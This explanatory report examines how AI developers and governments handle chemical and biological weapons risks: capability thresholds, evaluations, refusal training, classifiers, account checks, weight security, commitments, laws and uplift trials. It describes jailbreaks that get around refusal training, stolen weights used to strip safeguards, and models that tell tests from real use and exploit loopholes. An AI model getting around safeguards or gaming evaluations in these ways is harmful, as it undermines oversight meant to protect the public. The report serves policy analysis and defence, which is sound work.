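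Even fewer compulsory checks would apply if the company released only the protein-design software, and only to researchers. The generative AI measures would probably not apply, because the company would not be offering a service to the public. The Biosecurity Law would still govern laboratory work with the designs, but nothing clearly requires a check on the software itself. A specialised biological tool could therefore face fewer compulsory checks than an ordinary chatbot.

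A Chinese company may have less freedom in practice than the table suggests. The Cyberspace Administration oversaw the drafting of Framework 2.0 and also handles the registration of public chatbots. A company that needs its approval has a strong reason to follow its advice, even when the advice is officially voluntary. That pressure is weaker for a company that only publishes weights or sells a research tool, since it may never need the approval.

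## How do developer safeguards against weapons misuse work?

The Shanghai company in the last example could skip testing its chatbot for weapons risks because no Chinese rule clearly requires the test. Western developers have mostly been free to skip it too, but the largest have publicly promised to test. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, although a few governments have begun to write parts of them into law.

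The frameworks require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published the best-known versions.

### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It defines both in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on testing and safeguards published with the model in July 2026. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and the table gives their definitions from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and sets early-warning marks below them.

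| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the rare, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
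| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Help people with limited resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

CB-1 and High both concern amateurs and known weapons, so they address the fear of a lone attacker or small group. CB-2 and Critical concern new weapons, which matter more for states and well-funded organisations. None of the definitions puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningfully", so two evaluators can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed the threshold.

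Companies can also change their own thresholds, as Anthropic did when it rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an automated tracker of company policies, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The new wording looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still rated the model below CB-2, though it called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Under the old wording, the finding about well-resourced attackers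 might have put Mythos 5 over the threshold.

### Testing a model

Testing starts while a model is still in training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of the model and a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, then reports the highest score. Including the helpful-only version keeps refusals from being mistaken for a lack of knowledge. That version is also closer to what an attacker would have after defeating the safeguards.

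The cheapest tests consist of questions with known answers. Anthropic uses the virology questions on which OpenAI's o3 scored about twice the human experts' average, and considers a score notable if it reaches that average. Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, but evaluators now learn little about a new model when it passes the mark, because o3 had already passed it so easily.

Longer tests give the model software tools and a multi-stage task. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two virology tasks of this kind, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past manufacturers' checks. Opus 5 got past at least one check for seven of ten target pathogens, below Anthropic's lower threshold for concern, which is all ten. The company doubts that differences in this score would carry over to real orders.

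For CB-2, Anthropic works with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that has unpublished data on harmless sequences. In one task, the model studies RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of this group on both prediction and design. Anthropic describes the task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design new biological sequences. Someone who can optimise a sequence against a score still has to know which property to aim for and whether the result would work in a living organism.

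Expert red-teaming tests that kind of judgement. Specialists use the model as an attacker might and assess whether its help is any good. For its latest models, Anthropic has relied more on this evidence than on the automated scores. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 because of these weaknesses. The method depends on a few people, and another panel might reach a different view.

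Uplift trials are the most direct measure of the capabilities that the CB-1 and High thresholds describe. Researchers give two groups the same harmless stand-in task, one with access to the model and the other with only the internet or similar sources, and compare the results. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included such trials alongside expert red-teaming and knowledge questions.

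Trials with people are slow and expensive, so companies don't run them for every release. Anthropic gave Opus 5 only automated tests because it judged the model no more capable in this area than Mythos 5, and it did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons. It then placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 because that model was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. This approach is usually reasonable, but the conclusion about the new model depends on how good the tests were on the model it is compared with.

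The tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. Evaluators limit the time and computing power they give a model, and a patient attacker might allow more. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Ratings made as a precaution

The first precautionary step of 2025 came in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes security measures to make the model harder to steal and "a narrowly targeted set of deployment measures" against weapons misuse.

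OpenAI followed within two months. In June its executives said they expected upcoming models to reach High, according to Fortune (2025). In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and run code, as High in biology and chemistry, and in August it did the same with GPT-5. Google DeepMind took a smaller step with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, adding safeguards because it considered the model's technical knowledge an early warning sign, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

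This rating was once an exception but is now normal. By October 2026 Anthropic was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as having CB-1 abilities. TokenFeed, an anonymous site that summarises AI news, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic doesn't claim to have proved that any of its models belongs above CB-1. It argues that a model's exact level matters less once the safeguards are in place.

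Neither company has announced a biological or chemical rating at the higher level. Anthropic placed all its autumn releases below CB-2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September 2026, but for cyberattacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists seven main safety points about the launch. None is specific to biology, and a Critical rating for biology would presumably have been among them.

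Models with the same rating can have different safeguards. Anthropic treats both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, but Opus 5.5 has broader biology filters, which also restrict dual-use research. Sonnet 5.5 has only narrower filters, which block help with known weapons, because Anthropic estimates that it is much less able to help develop new ones. A scientist may therefore get an answer from Sonnet 5.5 that the filters on Opus 5.5 would block.

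### Teaching a model to refuse

After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further with examples and rewards to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This training doesn't reliably remove the underlying knowledge. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the training, and developers search for the same weaknesses before release.

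OpenAI uses automated attackers to test how well the model resists them on its own, without the classifiers that protect the public version. One evaluation uses a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cyberattacks. Half come from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training, because a model could otherwise do well simply by having seen similar prompts. In another evaluation, the attacker adapts its approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

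That rule is strict with good reason, since an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra resists such attacks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

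### Classifiers and account checks

Classifiers are separate from the model, so a user who persuades the model to cooperate must still get past them. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2024 for its ASL-3 safeguards, one classifier reads the user's request and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Slower checks then review completed conversations, with a lightweight model scanning for anything suspicious and a stronger one examining what it finds.

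If someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can retrain the classifiers on it, which is usually quicker than retraining the main model. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. For chemistry, it uses classifiers to block only high-priority weapons content with no dual use, and otherwise relies on monitoring.

Account checks look for signs of misuse that a single exchange can't show. Someone might ask ten questions that each look like coursework but together suggest a plan. A company that reviews an account's conversations together may notice the pattern and then refuse more of the user's requests, ban the user or contact the authorities. But a person can open a second account or move to a competitor, and the company will then see only part of the pattern.

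### An invented example

Even when a filter is very accurate, most of the conversations it flags can be harmless. In a hypothetical month, users hold 10 million conversations about biology, 100 of which are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
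|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier flags about 10,095 conversations, of which 95 (0.94%) are malicious. Dangerous users are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more flags than they do.

Improving the catch rate barely raises the share of flags that are real. Even if the classifier caught 99 of the 100 malicious conversations, fewer than 1% of its flags would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave about 1,000 false flags and raise the share of real ones to nearly 9%. For half the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 105,000.

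At ten minutes per flagged conversation, human reviewers would need almost 1,700 hours a month, or about ten people working full time. They would see more than 100 innocent conversations for each malicious one, and people who expect a false alarm tend to stop looking closely. The company could add a stronger automated check before human review. If that check passed on 90% of the malicious conversations and cleared 99% of the innocent ones, reviewers would receive only about 185 conversations a month, nearly half of them malicious. But the system would miss around 14 malicious conversations instead of five.

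A flag like this can justify blocking an answer, since an innocent user loses little, but not treating the user as a suspect. A company that reported every flag to the police would report about 105 innocent people for each real threat, assuming one conversation per person.

The false alarms would also be unevenly distributed. A student asking how cells divide would rarely set off the classifier, but a virologist might do so every week. Suppose researchers who work with pathogens and toxins hold 100,000 of the 10 million conversations and receive 9,000 of the 10,000 false flags. The classifier would then wrongly interrupt 9% of their conversations, although its overall error rate is 0.1%. These researchers develop vaccines and treatments, and they may switch to a model with weaker safeguards if the interruptions become too frequent.

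Real companies can't do this calculation exactly, because they don't know how many malicious conversations they have missed. If there were ten malicious conversations instead of 100, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

### Vetted access for scientists

Developers can reduce the burden on scientists by checking the person instead of each question. Anthropic's 2024 plan relaxes safeguards for a partner based on how trustworthy the partner is and whether the intended use is beneficial. In the invented example, exempting the pathogen researchers would remove 9,000 false flags and raise the share of flags that are correct from under 1% to nearly 9%, if none of the researchers were malicious.

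Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has the broader biology safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes and its Claude Security product.

Vetting shifts the risk to the users it exempts from safeguards. A dishonest insider at a respected institute would pass most identity and employment checks, and would then face fewer obstacles than a stranger. Vetting also leaves a private company to decide which laboratories are trustworthy. Researchers at a well-known university can easily prove their credentials, while an equally honest scientist at a small institute abroad may struggle to.

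### Protecting the weights

All these controls except refusal training depend on people using the model through the company's own systems. Someone who stole a model's weights could run a copy with no classifiers or account checks, and could train it to stop refusing.

Anthropic plans to give staff only temporary access to model weights, and to require a colleague's approval and a hardware security key for it. Its plan also calls for fake weights as bait for intruders, regular simulated attacks, and office sweeps for listening devices. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts who can open them, though it introduced these measures mainly because of the model's cyber abilities.

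Eight days before activating ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The standard is therefore not meant to stop a foreign intelligence service that has a recruit inside the company. A state with a weapons programme is also the kind of user that CB-2 is concerned with.

### When the safeguards are not ready

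The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Since 2023 Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not keep its safeguards in step with its models, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

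Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the change, begins by explaining that the company had hoped crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

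Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, it concluded that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

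The company considered defining the future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead it separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and regular Risk Reports. In these reports, it assesses all its models together and must address any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the industry.

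The explanation is candid, but it exposes a weakness in the if-then design. Uncertainty led Anthropic to add safeguards in 2025, when it had the means to do so. But Anthropic also cited uncertainty as one reason for loosening its pledge to pause when it faced safeguards it might not be able to build, which is when the pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a promise nobody expects a company to keep has little value, and that an honest account of the gaps is more useful to governments. The protections for CB-1 models remain in place.

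In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification does not restore the pledge. Later that month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Reviewers will see a version with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly, but nothing in the February announcement lets them stop a release.

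## Why did Western governments rely on developers?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because no law had required it. In 2023 the United States and its allies chose to ask AI companies for promises and said laws would come later. The European Union and a few American states have now passed some of those laws.

### Promises before laws

In July 2023 President Joe Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, where they agreed to eight commitments. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find weaknesses, paying particular attention to whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, share information about dangerous abilities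 with governments and one another, and publish their safety results.

The promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful overall than any already released. A company that matched GPT-4, one of the leading models of the day, took on no extra obligations, and a specialised biological AI tool would hardly have counted. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the promises to cover any model stronger than the signatory's own best. But the new text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), called for attention to weapons risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

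Biden's officials presented the promises as a stopgap that the companies intended to keep until regulations on the same issues took effect. The July text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security agreed in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a good first step, but said they had to lead to binding rules.

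In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order set a computing-power threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it could cover biological AI tools that the voluntary commitments made that July had missed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the order, although they were meant to be a stopgap until binding rules were in place.

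Allied governments took a similar path. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, and listed biotechnology among the areas that worried them most.

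At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. They promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) says the thresholds should fit the international agreements that a company's home government has joined, which for most governments include the BWC and the CWC. One signatory, Zhipu, is Chinese. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why, so it would be hard to call Anthropic's 2026 revision a breach.

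Ministers met the following day. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also noted the importance of acting consistently with the two treaties, so the governments that relied on developers did not see themselves as replacing them. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

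### Testers without powers

Britain and the United States each set up a government testing institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release for skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The British institute also studies chemistry. Its staff test whether a model can help people plan and troubleshoot laboratory work, and they try to break developers' safeguards.

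Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Both rely on agreements that companies enter voluntarily, so testers who are too harsh could lose access to models, although the companies also benefit from government expertise, some of which is classified.

The American institute, CAISI, has weakened as models have become more capable. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings on matters such as bioweapons. Others think that being closer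 to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

CAISSI is still doing some work on chemistry. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test contains 600 chemistry questions that could have peaceful or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use, and they did not become more willing to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell. These results show that an outside tester can learn something about safeguards that a company's own tests may miss, since those often use plainly harmful requests. Accurate answers to ambiguous questions are not evidence that a novice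 could make a weapon. Scale is also not wholly disinterested, since it signed the White House commitments in September 2023.

A newer federal scheme does not cover biology. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based only on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

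The scheme is hard to judge because it is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August but had not released it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same agency sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. She wants federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, to check the assessments. The same objection would apply if the government extended the scheme to biology, where experts disagree about what a test result means.

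### The argument for relying on developers

No government has published a full argument for this approach, but officials' statements and choices supply its parts:

1. The most worrying user is a person or small group, not a state.
2. Only the developer can see how its model works and what people do with it.
3. Treaties take decades to negotiate and bind only states.
4. Binding rules could cost Western companies their lead over rivals, above all in China.

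If all four are true, it makes sense for the company to police its own model while governments advise it and run tests when invited.

The Seoul ministers' statement reflects the concern about non-state actors, and the evidence partly supports that concern, since states have their own specialists. But Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. The person most likely to benefit may therefore have a degree and perhaps a laboratory job, and might pass an account check.

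Focusing on non-state actors also leaves out state programmes, such as the one the State Department says Russia has. A chatbot's refusal will do little to stop a government that can train its own model. Even if the main danger is a private attacker, it doesn't follow that companies should set the rules. A government worried about terrorists could regulate chatbots as part of its duties under Resolution 1540.

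The strongest part of the argument for relying on developers is their unique view of their own models. No inspector in Geneva or Washington could run the filters and account checks that a company runs on its own service. This shows that the company must do the work, but not that it should decide whether the work is adequate. A drug company knows more about its product than any regulator, but the regulator still decides whether to approve it.

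There is also some evidence on how well companies account for their work when nobody can compel them to. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

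A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have taken precautions. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and several of the 11 barely develop models of their own. Still, the White House had created no way to check, so the public could not tell a careful company from a careless one. Anthropic and OpenAI both promote independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what the evaluators see or stop using them.

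The BWC's long stalemate over verification supports the complaint that treaties are slow. But national law can move faster and can bind private companies. Biden's executive order came about three months after the first voluntary commitments and applied directly to companies. The slowness of treaty talks is a reason not to wait for a protocol, but it doesn't justify avoiding national law.

Fear of losing the lead has had the most visible effect on recent American policy. Trump had planned to sign the June 2026 order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. A newsletter post, binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), quotes him as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed in June cut the government's access under the voluntary scheme from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President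 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the reasoning behind such changes. He argues that leads in AI don't last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards would give up lasting protection for a few months' advantage. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that abandoning checks such as model evaluations would help bioweapon capabilities spread.

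His evidence on how quickly rivals catch up is stronger than his evidence on what rules cost. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. People who want to protect the lead could also object that a narrow gap makes every month more valuable, especially if AI begins to speed up its own development, though this objection is strongest against rules that delay a release for months. The largest American companies already test their models for weapons risks, so a law requiring those tests would mainly burden companies that had skipped them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support.

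The four claims are good reasons to have developer safeguards but much weaker reasons to leave them voluntary. Only the fear of losing the lead is an argument against binding national rules, and its strength depends on how much a particular rule would slow companies down.

### What has become law

Lawmakers in Europe and in American states have since made some of the promises legal duties. The table lists the main measures. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model, a rough measure of its size.

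| Measure | Whom it binds | What it demands | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
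| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

The EU AI Act is the strictest Western law on general-purpose AI models. Its duties for these models began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Neither the British nor the American testing institute has comparable powers.

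A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Every signatory must assess four specified risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must consider whether a model makes it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse. They must set risk levels in advance, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

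California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, so it uses a version of the uplift concept.

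SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. But the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore rewrite a weapons threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026, without breaking the law.

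The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. A $1 million fine would affect such a company mostly through bad publicity.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up frontier models, in SB 315. Congress might override some of these state measures. A bipartisan draft released in mid-2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

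The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, made further promises when they signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Their companies agreed to monitor models for dangers including "biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

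The commitment to an outside auditor goes further than the 2023 promises, which included external testing of models but not an outside check of a company's whole system of controls. However, each auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific enough to judge and open to public verification, and the accord does not clearly meet either condition. It allows that lawmakers might later turn its measures into law, much as the White House had said of its 2023 commitments.

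### Is it still self-regulation?

"Western reliance on self-regulation" still fairly describes Britain, which has no law requiring developers to test for weapons risks, and the American federal government. It does not describe the European Union, where a company that ignores these risks can face a large fine or lose the right to sell its model. California and New York fall in between, because their laws penalize companies for breaking rules that the companies largely wrote.

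Even in Europe, developers still do most of the testing and propose the thresholds, and no Western government requires a general licence before a model's release. The European and state laws apply to large general-purpose models, so they usually do not cover specialised tools that design proteins or viral genomes. Biden's order had set a lower threshold for such models, and nothing has replaced it at federal level.

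## Do developer safeguards reduce the danger?

Safeguards lower the danger only if they withhold help that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. The size of the reduction depends on how much an unprotected model would help and how much of that help the safeguards remove. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people try to make a weapon and ten would succeed with the internet alone. If an unprotected model multiplied their chances by 1.4, 14 would succeed, and safeguards that kept the model's help from half of the 1,000 would bring the number down to 12. If the model multiplied their chances by four, the same safeguards would cut the number from 40 to 25.

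### What AI adds for beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory experiment, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The chatbots ran without the companies' safety classifiers, though presumably with their trained refusals, so the trial came close to testing unprotected models.

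Participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus. Nobody taught participants techniques or told them which supplies to choose, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

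Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

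Because so few people finished, the researchers then fitted a statistical model that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that a person with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as someone without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (well over double). They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

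The main comparison is also weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group would finish. At the rate they actually saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a true doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant nine or ten finishers in the AI group instead of five.

The chat transcripts help explain why the models did not help participants more. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them the wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA. So although the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, it was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group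 came to think less of the AI's help, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true, for the gap between the models' high test scores and these results. Beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, in which case test scores overstate the danger from amateurs. Or the participants, who had only four hours of training in using chatbots, may not have used them effectively, in which case the trial understates what a practised user could do.

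Work done entirely on a computer gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI.

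The models on their own often beat the novices who were using them, which explains much of the fourfold gain. A novice can do well on a problem with a written answer by passing on the model's answer, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the instructions. The study had weaker controls than the laboratory trial, since Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some people in the internet group used AI. But such cheating would have narrowed the gap between the groups, so it can't explain the gain.

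Earlier studies show the same split between planning and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In 2024, an exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts both found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic measured uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in a trial without laboratory work, but its laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind often had only eight to ten participants, so the exact ratios mean little. It is more informative that AI's help with planning became measurable before its help with laboratory work did.

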